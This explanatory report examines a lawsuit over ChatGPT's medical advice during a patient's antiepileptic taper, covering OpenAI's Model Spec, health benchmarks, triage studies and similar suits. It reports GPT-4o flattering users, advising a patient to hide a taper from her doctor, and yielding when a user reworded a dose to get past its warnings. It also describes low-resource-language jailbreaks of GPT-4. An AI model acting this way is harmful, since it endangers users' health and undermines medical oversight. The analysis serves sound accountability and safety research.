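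OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each rule one of five levels of authority. Messages from OpenAI, developers and users also have levels, but the model's own earlier replies and tool outputs, such as web search results, have no authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level | Who can change a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
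| Root | Nobody, during a conversation | Respect copyright |
| System | OpenAI | Don't write erotica |
| Developer | OpenAI, and developers who build on its models | Don't give definitive medical advice |
| User | All of these, and users who ask explicitly | Don't be gratuitously abusive |
| Guideline | All of these, and users who only imply it | Don't swear |

A default is a rule that someone with enough authority may change by instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

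### Medical advice and copyright

The rule on medical advice is a developer-level default. The model should give people information but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and it should add a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help, or both. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. In the good answer, the model explains a common cause, mentions others, and advises anyone with a known medical condition to see a doctor. In the bad answer, it just tells the user that they have orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it told Wan that her blank spell was a "low-power mode", which isn't a real medical condition.

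The copyright rule is at Root level. In OpenAI's examples, the model declines to reproduce a song's full lyrics or get around a newspaper's paywall.

The parents are therefore right that the copyright rule is firmer, but wrong that users may override the medical one. The medical rule is a developer-level rule, which outranks a user's message, so Wan could not override it by saying that she distrusted doctors. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI mentions only the defaults that users can change when it introduces its defaults, and elsewhere it sometimes uses "user" to mean both users and developers.

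In ChatGPT, OpenAI can act as the developer. It also promised that personalisation in ChatGPT, which should include stored notes about a user's preferences, would never override anything above a guideline. The main exception would be a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that an outside developer sets up with its own instructions. No published account mentions Wan using one. If she didn't, only OpenAI could have relaxed the rule for her, and the system prompt from January 2026 would show whether it did.

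This correction doesn't clearly favour either side. The parents can no longer argue that OpenAI let patients waive their own protection, but OpenAI can't argue that Wan waived it. Whether the Model Spec can help prove a design defect is a separate legal question.

There is a decent reason to treat the two rules differently. A hospital may want software that gives its doctors a definite answer about a dose, and a Root rule would forbid that. Few developers have as good a reason to reproduce songs they have no rights to. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, in November 2026 OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models configured for healthcare, which can search and cite medical research.

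But OpenAI could have accommodated hospitals and still set a firmer rule in its consumer app, since the System level exists partly to let the company vary rules between products. The parents can also point out that the Model Spec's stated aims include protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", and that copyright holders were already suing the company.

The medical rule predates January. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it at developer level in the February 2025 version, so it also covered the exchange that May in which ChatGPT told Wan she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor.

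### The Root rule on physical harm

The comparison with copyright leaves out a Root-level rule that may matter more. Under this rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm and avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm". It should instead admit that it lacks the relevant training, suggest safety precautions and keep to generally accepted advice. Developers, users and OpenAI's own system messages cannot override this rule.

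Whether the rule covered Wan's conversations depends on the words "imminent" and "immediate". On the first day of the taper, the danger was spread over several weeks, so OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply. That argument is much weaker for the blank spell, because Wan was coming off her epilepsy drug and had just described a likely seizure, and another could have followed within hours. It is also much weaker for the exchange in which she asked about restarting lamotrigine and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero.

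OpenAI had foreseen this general kind of danger. It gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of the mistakes its models might make even when they understand what a user wants.

In October 2025, OpenAI added another Root rule, which forbids the model from having a relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. Wan saw ChatGPT as a friend and called her parents less often. That alone doesn't establish a breach, since the rule allows users to see the model as a companion. The evidence in the published excerpts is stronger for ChatGPT weakening her trust in doctors than for it discouraging her from talking to her family.

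### Why a model can break a rule nobody has changed

Training a model on a rule makes it more likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI also admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. ChatGPT could therefore give Wan definitive medical advice even though the default against it was still in place.

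Even a well-trained model will break a rule if it gives enough answers. Wan voiced worry about the taper 158 times. If a model follows a rule in 99 per cent of its answers, and each answer is independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 158 answers is 1 − 0.99^158, or about 80 per cent.

However, WPXI reported that ChatGPT left out advice to consult a doctor most of the time, so occasional slips don't explain her logs. Either GPT-4o had never learned the rule well, or something in the conversations weakened it. OpenAI also had a rule against the second possibility, which said that a model should not let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", affect how it interprets higher-level rules. If GPT-4o had followed this rule, its early praise for the taper would not have made later cautions less likely. It is hard to train a model to follow this rule because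 each reply continues the earlier text.

The model's age may also have mattered. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month as the first Model Spec. Publishing a new rule doesn't change an existing model, so OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4o again on each revision. By October 2025, GPT-4o was an old model that OpenAI had already tried to retire once. OpenAI may never have trained it on the rule about human relationships. The company's training records could show whether it did.

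Language is another possible cause. The parents allege that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse medical advice because Wan wrote in Chinese, 凤凰网 reports. This is plausible, since developers have tended to do more safety training and testing in English, and a model may not apply that training equally well in other languages. The rule on medical advice makes no exception for language. Researchers could test the allegation by giving the same version of GPT-4o matched conversations in Chinese and English and comparing how often it told the user to see a doctor.

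From October 2025, OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, a newer model. OpenAI had not built this second safeguard for medical questions, and a calm question about the next dose of lamotrigine might not have shown any signs of distress.

### Later revisions of the Model Spec

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. ChatGPT had based Wan's taper on one such premise, that lamotrigine was causing her speech problems.

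OpenAI published a much larger revision of its Model Spec on 29 October, two days after the parents sued. The revision was probably not a response to the suit, since OpenAI could hardly have rewritten such a long document in two days. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's rules around five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also adjusted some defaults and added guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people want.

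Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found that the levels of authority are essentially unchanged, but that the stated purpose of Root rules puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. He considers that a change for the worse, though he adds that most of the key elements remain.

He also describes OpenAI's position that the model should warn a user about a bad decision and then let them decide. This is a reasonable approach to an adult's choices about her own body, provided she gets the warning, and OpenAI might want to defend the taper on similar grounds. But ChatGPT gave Wan far more reassurance than caution, and it misdescribed the symptoms she would have needed to weigh.

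The new text does not by itself make ChatGPT safer. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully reflect this version either and that it is exploring new training methods.

### The usage policy on licensed advice

The Model Spec describes how the model should behave, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* bind its customers. From 29 October 2025, the policies prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a suitable professional took part. The clause gave law and medicine as examples.

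Some people online took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, denied it and said that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. He said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but could help people understand it. Earlier policies had contained similar language.

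Lawyers saw the clause mainly as protection for the company. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, told clients that people could still ask for medical advice and that OpenAI was essentially trying to limit its liability for the answers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise described an effort to shift responsibility to users.

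OpenAI might therefore argue that Wan broke the policy by using ChatGPT to plan her taper, but this argument would be weak. "Provision" of advice describes giving it to others better than it describes a patient asking for herself. And if the word covers answering a patient's question, ChatGPT itself was doing what OpenAI had forbidden its customers to do.

The company has since made the clause clearer. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, the ban covers "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. Wan's questions would plainly fall outside that wording, but the older wording applied to her. OpenAI announced the new version on 21 October, six days before the suit, and its list of changes doesn't include this one.

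### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, nine days before the planned start of Wan's taper, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of the app for health questions. Users can connect their medical records and fitness-app data for ChatGPT to use in its answers. OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance plans. It said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not for diagnosis or treatment.

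OpenAI first opened it to a small group of users and put others on a waiting list. No published account says that Wan had access, and she could discuss her medication in an ordinary chat without it. The protections OpenAI advertised were largely about privacy, such as keeping health conversations separate from other chats. They would not have stopped a model from giving bad advice about a dose.

The launch is more useful as evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, so it can't easily claim that a question about medication was an unexpected use. It was also encouraging people to use ChatGPT for more of their health matters while still offering GPT-4o to paying customers.

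### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the case was heartbreaking and involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He said newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention, asking for missing background and giving clear next steps. According to 凤凰网's account of the reply, OpenAI also continually evaluates harmful answers and tests its models with clinicians. Pusateri said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, but that OpenAI believes AI can help people understand health information, deal with insurance and complicated health systems, and prepare to see a doctor.

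Nobody can now choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because OpenAI has removed it. That addresses a concern about future use but not the parents' allegations, since the model was still available on the estimated day of Wan's death. The removal doesn't appear to have been a safety measure. OpenAI retired GPT-4o together with several other old models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and kept it available to developers.

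Pusateri's claim about newer models has some published support. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote the criteria for a good answer, and another model marks each answer against them. Several groups of questions closely match his claims, testing whether a model refers emergencies to a doctor and asks for missing information. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent, while o3, a reasoning model released that April, scored 60 per cent.

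This is evidence of progress, but most of the test conversations are only a few messages long, so they can't show how a model behaves after weeks of discussion with somebody who wants to stop a drug. The scores are also awkward for OpenAI because, eight months before the taper, the company had tested GPT-4o on health questions and found its answers much worse than those of another model it already offered.

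Better questions about missing background might not have helped Wan much, because she had already told ChatGPT about her epilepsy, her dose, the taper and her symptoms. She needed a model that recognised the blank spell as urgent and kept telling her so. Clear next steps help only if they are right, and ChatGPT had already given her a clear instruction to stay at a zero dose the next day.

OpenAI's release notes include no medical test results for the newer models, and some of the changes they describe could make the models less cautious. In March 2026 the company advertised that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer unnecessary "caveats". That may be good for most users, who don't want a warning attached to every answer, but OpenAI would need to show that the model still gives necessary warnings.

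In October 2026, on the same day as the revised Model Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce overly flattering language. The update went to people using ChatGPT free or on its cheapest paid plan. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that ChatGPT can switch to when a customer reaches the GPT-6 message limit. Someone who pays to talk to ChatGPT for hours, as Wan almost certainly did, would still mostly get the unchanged model. That model may already have been less flattering, but the release note gives no figures for either model. Independent tests are a better guide to how newer models handle medical questions.

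Pusateri's last point, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, is true and consistent with what OpenAI has told users for years. It would be a stronger defence if ChatGPT had only given Wan poor information that her doctors could correct. Her parents allege that it advised her to hide the taper from a doctor, which kept her from getting medical care. Pusateri also recommended using ChatGPT to prepare for appointments, and according to the complaint, it gave Wan this advice before her appointment on 29 January.

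## Experiments on chatbots as medical advisers

The main published support for Pusateri's claim that newer models give better health advice is HealthBench, which scores a model's written answers. A patient also has to decide what to tell the chatbot, understand the reply and act on it. Researchers have tested some of these steps with members of the public and found that a model that does well in an exam can still be of little help to the person using it.

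### A randomised trial with the public

Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), they gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used their usual methods, such as an internet search or their own judgement.

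Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the study used ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and three models, including GPT-4o. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right step in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group did at least as well as the people using the models.

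Bean's team examined about 30 of the conversations. Users often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. When two people described the same bleeding on the brain, the chatbot told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital and the one who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room.

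Wan had already given ChatGPT the important facts, so the models' score when tested without users is more relevant to her. Even with a doctor's full description of the case, the models chose the wrong next step more than four times in ten. This is an average over three models, so GPT-4o alone may have done better or worse.

The control group is also relevant because Wan might have searched the web if she had not had ChatGPT. She would easily have found warnings against stopping epilepsy drugs without a doctor. The trial suggests that, on average, a chatbot is no better than a web search for this kind of decision. But a web page's warning doesn't change when the reader objects, and the page can't draw up a new timetable for her.

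The trial probably understates how selectively a real patient might use a chatbot's advice, because its participants were acting out somebody else's illness and had no reason to prefer one answer. Wan was deciding about her own medication and badly wanted to hear that she could take less of it.

### Judging how urgent a symptom is

In early February, the day after Wan went silent during a phone call with her father, she described the episode to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked whether it should be all right. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT told her not to worry too much about her health. Her question called for triage, a judgment of how urgently a person needs care.

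Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well ChatGPT Health, the health section OpenAI had just added to its app, judges how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

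ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52 per cent. But the 64 responses came from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test, on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

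The chatbot's explanations are more useful than its error rate for understanding Wan's case. In one asthma case, it identified the patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign that his breathing was failing, then reassured him partly because he could still speak in full sentences. GPT-4o similarly dismissed Wan's trouble with reading as an effect of her taper.

In cases where doctors could reasonably disagree about the urgency, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3 per cent of responses when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 per cent otherwise. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. This is good evidence that irrelevant reassurance can affect the model's recommendations, but weak evidence that it makes them less urgent.

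Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues dispute the 52 per cent figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia.

| How the models received and answered the four emergency cases | Rated too low |
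|---|---|
| Original wording, with one of four levels to choose | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answered freely | 50% |
| The same patient-style message, answered with one letter | 21% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free answers to the four-level scale. Whenever they rated an answer too low, they put it at the second-highest level, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers included advice to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or the symptoms returned. A doctor who checked two of them considered the advice safe.

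This criticism is mostly convincing. Ramaswamy and colleagues' figure covers two illnesses under a rigid answer format, so it does not measure the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe. Even the six models they tested, given the original wording, recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient in only 4 of 12 runs when he had no measurements to report.

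The models were generally less accurate without measurements. Their free answers fell within the acceptable range 84.7 per cent of the time when the case included test results or vital signs, and 72.6 per cent when it described only symptoms. Wan had declined the blood test, so during the taper she could give ChatGPT little except descriptions of how she felt.

About 60 per cent of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. That is reasonable for a first reply, but it means that much of the safety of such advice depends on the second and third replies, which neither team tested.

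### HealthBench and newer models

HealthBench comes closer to ordinary use because a model answers health conversations in its own words. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the answers using the doctors' criteria, which award points for useful content and deduct them for harmful content. Because the doctors decided what counts as good advice, OpenAI has less influence on the results, but it still owns the test, the marking model and many of the models tested.

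A model with a good average score can still give a few dangerous answers. To measure worst-case performance on HealthBench, OpenAI had models answer the same question repeatedly and looked at the worst answer. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that this score is a third lower than the average. The worst-case score is more informative than the average for someone like Wan, who kept raising her worries and could act on whichever answer she liked best.

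OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well on health tests as OpenAI's most capable models and substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March. OpenAI designs its Instant models for quick everyday questions, so the improvement should reach many people who don't choose a model themselves.

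Newer scores often come from HealthBench Professional, which tests models on tasks from doctors' work. About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately trying to make a model fail, according to an abstract on Wizwand, a site that collects test results. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists GPT-5 at 46.2, GPT-5.4 at 48.1 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which uses GPT-5.4, at 59. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored below all three. LLM Reference, a similar site, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026.

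The 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the clinicians' version of ChatGPT shows how much the product around a model can affect its performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it needed attention. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90 per cent accuracy, the highest in their study, though they ran the test only once. OpenAI might therefore have been able to make GPT-4o safer without replacing it.

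Difficult conversations remain a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 challenging examples, according to LLM Reference. The model missed much of what doctors wanted from it, but the score doesn't mean that two thirds of its answers were dangerous, because an answer also loses credit for leaving out helpful information.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, an independent test of chatbots on breathing problems, also found that current models still make mistakes about urgency. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses, compared with 14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 20 for Grok 4.1. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50, or 8 per cent. That is encouraging compared with the figures for ChatGPT Health, but the two tests used different cases, so the results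 don't show how much OpenAI's models improved.

### The disappearance of disclaimers

Answers from AI models have become less likely to include a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 common health questions from the web to a range of models three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models.

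Disclaimers were already rare in answers about drugs, however. The only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included them in 80.7 per cent of its mental health answers but only 0.3 per cent of its answers about medication safety and interactions. The 2023 models gave none on medication. Wan would probably have seen few disclaimers about lamotrigine even if OpenAI had kept to its earlier practice.

The researchers counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as that it was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, so their results don't show that chatbots became less likely to give that advice. ChatGPT's caution to Wan on the first day of her plan would not have counted as a disclaimer, though it was more useful than one because she could act on it.

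In the tests on medical images, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave disclaimers 11.7 per cent of the time when asked to interpret mammograms. The August version did so 1.7 per cent of the time, and the November version never did. OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour considerably within six months under the same name. Results from one version of GPT-4o, including Bean's, may therefore not apply to the version that answered Wan in January 2026.

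### GPT-4o in a Kenyan clinic

Some of the best evidence of benefit also comes from a test of GPT-4o. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, used it in AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. In a sample of records that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

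Patients' own reports afterwards showed no clear difference, so the study doesn't establish that they recovered better. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. Still, the study was large and took place in real clinics, and fewer treatment errors are valuable in themselves.

The first version of Penda's AI tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. After auditing 100 cases, Penda redesigned the tool to give feedback unprompted at important decisions, without producing so many alerts that clinicians would ignore them. The clinician could examine the patient and reject a bad suggestion.

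Wan, by contrast, was a patient with no clinical training, and the doctor who could have caught a mistake did not know about the plan. The Kenyan results support Pusateri's general point that AI can improve care, but they are evidence for using it with a clinician and offer little support for using it in place of one.

### Chinese and English

Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT may have been less likely to refuse to give medical advice because she wrote in Chinese, her native language. According to 凤凰网, they also allege that OpenAI did not warn users that its safeguards were weaker in Chinese. The second allegation depends on the first and on whether OpenAI knew of any difference.

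Earlier models gave worse health answers in languages other than English. Jin, Chandra, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Better to Ask in English*, put health questions to GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Outside English, the answers were about 18 per cent less likely to be correct and less consistent. This supports a claim about the quality of answers, but a model can give poorer answers in Chinese and still refuse as often as it does in English.

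Research on refusals has found the largest differences in languages with little written material for training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests for *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. GPT-4 complied with about 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 79 per cent in at least one of several less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. In a group of widely used languages that included Mandarin, it complied with about 11 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the English one, because the researchers tried each request in every language of the group, which gave it several chances to succeed.

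These results make the parents' allegation plausible but don't confirm it for GPT-4o. The study of refusals tested an older model on requests for help with things like crime, which developers train models firmly to reject. GPT-4o may have been trained much less firmly against giving definitive medical advice in every language. If so, switching to English would have made little difference.

It may have been weak in English too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on drug names, GPT-4o complied with all 50 illogical requests in English. The language of Wan's messages may have made the advice she received worse, but it isn't needed to explain why ChatGPT gave that advice.

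Her own logs might help if she also asked medical questions in English. Simply comparing the two languages could mislead, because she may have used English for routine letters and Chinese for her fears. Comparing matched conversations would avoid this. About 200 conversations in each language would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of answers that failed to mention a doctor. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would take about 3,800 in each, so a small study that found no difference would not prove that the safeguards were equal.

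Bean's group plans to repeat its trial in other languages. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists medication safety and use in languages other than English among the subjects Ramaswamy's team plans to study next.

### Single answers and a month of conversation

凤凰网 reports that Wan first asked about reducing her lamotrigine from 400 milligrams a day to 300, and that ChatGPT called this reasonable and entirely achievable. As she asked further questions, it produced timetables for lower doses. A test with only one question and one answer would have missed the later discussion of reducing the dose to zero.

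The experiments differ from her case mainly in who was asking and for how long.

| Evidence | Person asking | Length | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean's trial | Members of the public acting out a scenario | One short conversation | GPT-4o and two others |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Researchers | One answer | ChatGPT Health |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Researchers | One answer | Six newer models |
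| HealthBench | Simulated patients and clinicians | Usually a few messages | Many, including GPT-4o |
| Penda Health | Clinicians treating real patients | One clinic visit | GPT-4o |
| Wan's taper | A patient hoping for a particular answer | 27 days, perhaps 5,800 messages from her | Mainly GPT-4o |

A long conversation can make a model less reliable even when the user isn't pressing it. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, on the same tasks, given either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was an average of 39 per cent lower when the information came in pieces. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and then build on it. The tasks were things like writing code and solving arithmetic problems, so the drop may not be the same size in medicine. But Wan also supplied the important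 facts in pieces, over several weeks, after ChatGPT had already endorsed a smaller dose.

Researchers can study real patients over longer periods. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients answered daily questions about their use of chatbots, supplied transcripts, and described what they had discussed with human doctors and how the doctors' advice differed from the chatbots'. Unlike an exam question, this method could reveal that a patient was hiding a change in medication. However, a patient who hides something from a doctor may also hide it from a researcher, and researchers who saw a patient reducing a dose dangerously would have to intervene.

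Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a safer method, in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance. In a case like Wan's, the scripted patient could first ask for a smaller dose, then object to any caution, report a blank spell, ask what to tell her doctor, and finally ask about restarting the drug. Researchers would score every answer instead of only the first. The scripted replies won't always fit what a model writes, but researchers could use them to compare GPT-4o with its successors under the same pressure.

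On present evidence, a newer model would probably have handled Wan's first question better and been more likely to treat the silent phone call as urgent. It is much less certain that the model would have kept giving good advice for four weeks. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna often gave up its leading diagnosis when a simulated patient pressed it for only three turns.

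## Other reported harms after chatbot medical advice

Before Wan's parents sued OpenAI, a pastor who survived blood clots in his lungs and the family of a student who died of an overdose had sued the company over medical advice in the same San Francisco court earlier in 2026. Both men used GPT-4o for about a year. Like Wan's logs, their conversations show how ChatGPT's advice changed over time, though much of what the public knows about these conversations comes from the plaintiffs.

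### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025, aged 19. He had taken alcohol, Xanax (a prescription drug for anxiety) and kratom (a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects), a combination that can stop a person's breathing. His family sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

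His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, had already shared 18 months of his chat logs with SFGATE, a San Francisco news site. *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) reports that in November 2023 Nelson asked how much kratom would get him high without an overdose. ChatGPT refused and referred him to a health professional. By 2025 it was recommending doses of several drugs and music to go with them.

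The family blames the change on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. PPC Land describes a screenshot from April 2024 in which ChatGPT still refused to discuss recreational drugs. In June, ChatGPT stored a note about Nelson's substance abuse, and the family alleges that it used notes like this to tailor its drug advice to him. By the end, he and ChatGPT were exchanging about 1,400 messages a month, roughly as many as Wan sent in a week.

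Nelson also got around ChatGPT's warnings. In February 2025 it told him that a high dose of Xanax was unsafe with cannabis. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and it told him how to combine them. On 17 May someone using his account, apparently a friend, wrote that Nelson had taken an enormous amount of Xanax, and ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency. Over the next ten hours its answers became more permissive. When Nelson asked about blurred vision but said he didn't want to hear about the dangers, it told him the blurring was probably a temporary side effect.

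Shortly after midnight on the day he died, Nelson asked whether Xanax would ease nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose, though it could have first asked whether he had been drinking. Nelson's blood alcohol was 0.125 per cent, well over the usual American driving limit of 0.08, so OpenAI can argue that he ignored the condition about alcohol. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any amount of Xanax to someone on kratom.

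Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, overstated the case when he said in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT had not given "even the most basic warning" that the mixture could be fatal. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT had told Nelson in the same conversation that people stop breathing from mixing sedatives in this way. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports that the family makes a better argument in the complaint, where they acknowledge a warning but allege that ChatGPT never told him to get urgent medical help.

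OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Nelson had used was no longer available, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company later gave a very similar reply about Wan.

### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026. CBS News reported the lawsuit the next day in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, describes in detail his 13 months of using GPT-4o.

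Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. When he asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him when to seek medical attention. In February 2025 it interpreted a prostate test without advising him to see a doctor, then offered to help with a treatment plan. In March it gave him a daily dosing schedule for supplements.

On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay where he was. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before he collapsed, he mentioned a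 tender groin, and ChatGPT told him this was not dangerous.

On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. The hospital records are some of the strongest evidence in the case because staff wrote them a year before he sued. One doctor rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia, and his occupational therapists noted that he had relied on inaccurate information from ChatGPT.

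The records are less clear about how the advice hurt him. His doctors thought the embolism developed because he moved too little, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner a direct cause. But they also thought his earlier symptoms might have come from smaller clots. If so, he was already ill before ChatGPT recommended the recliner, and the advice did most of its harm by delaying a diagnosis. Winters favours this account. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. Both explanations could be true, since sitting still can make an existing clotting problem worse. He might have spent much of that time in a chair anyway, because he felt faint whenever he stood.

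The day after the embolism, ChatGPT encouraged Winters to recover at home instead of going to the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. When he replied that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it dismissed her advice as pressure.

According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, OpenAI responded that it tells people in its terms not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care.

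### Bromide poisoning and stopped medication

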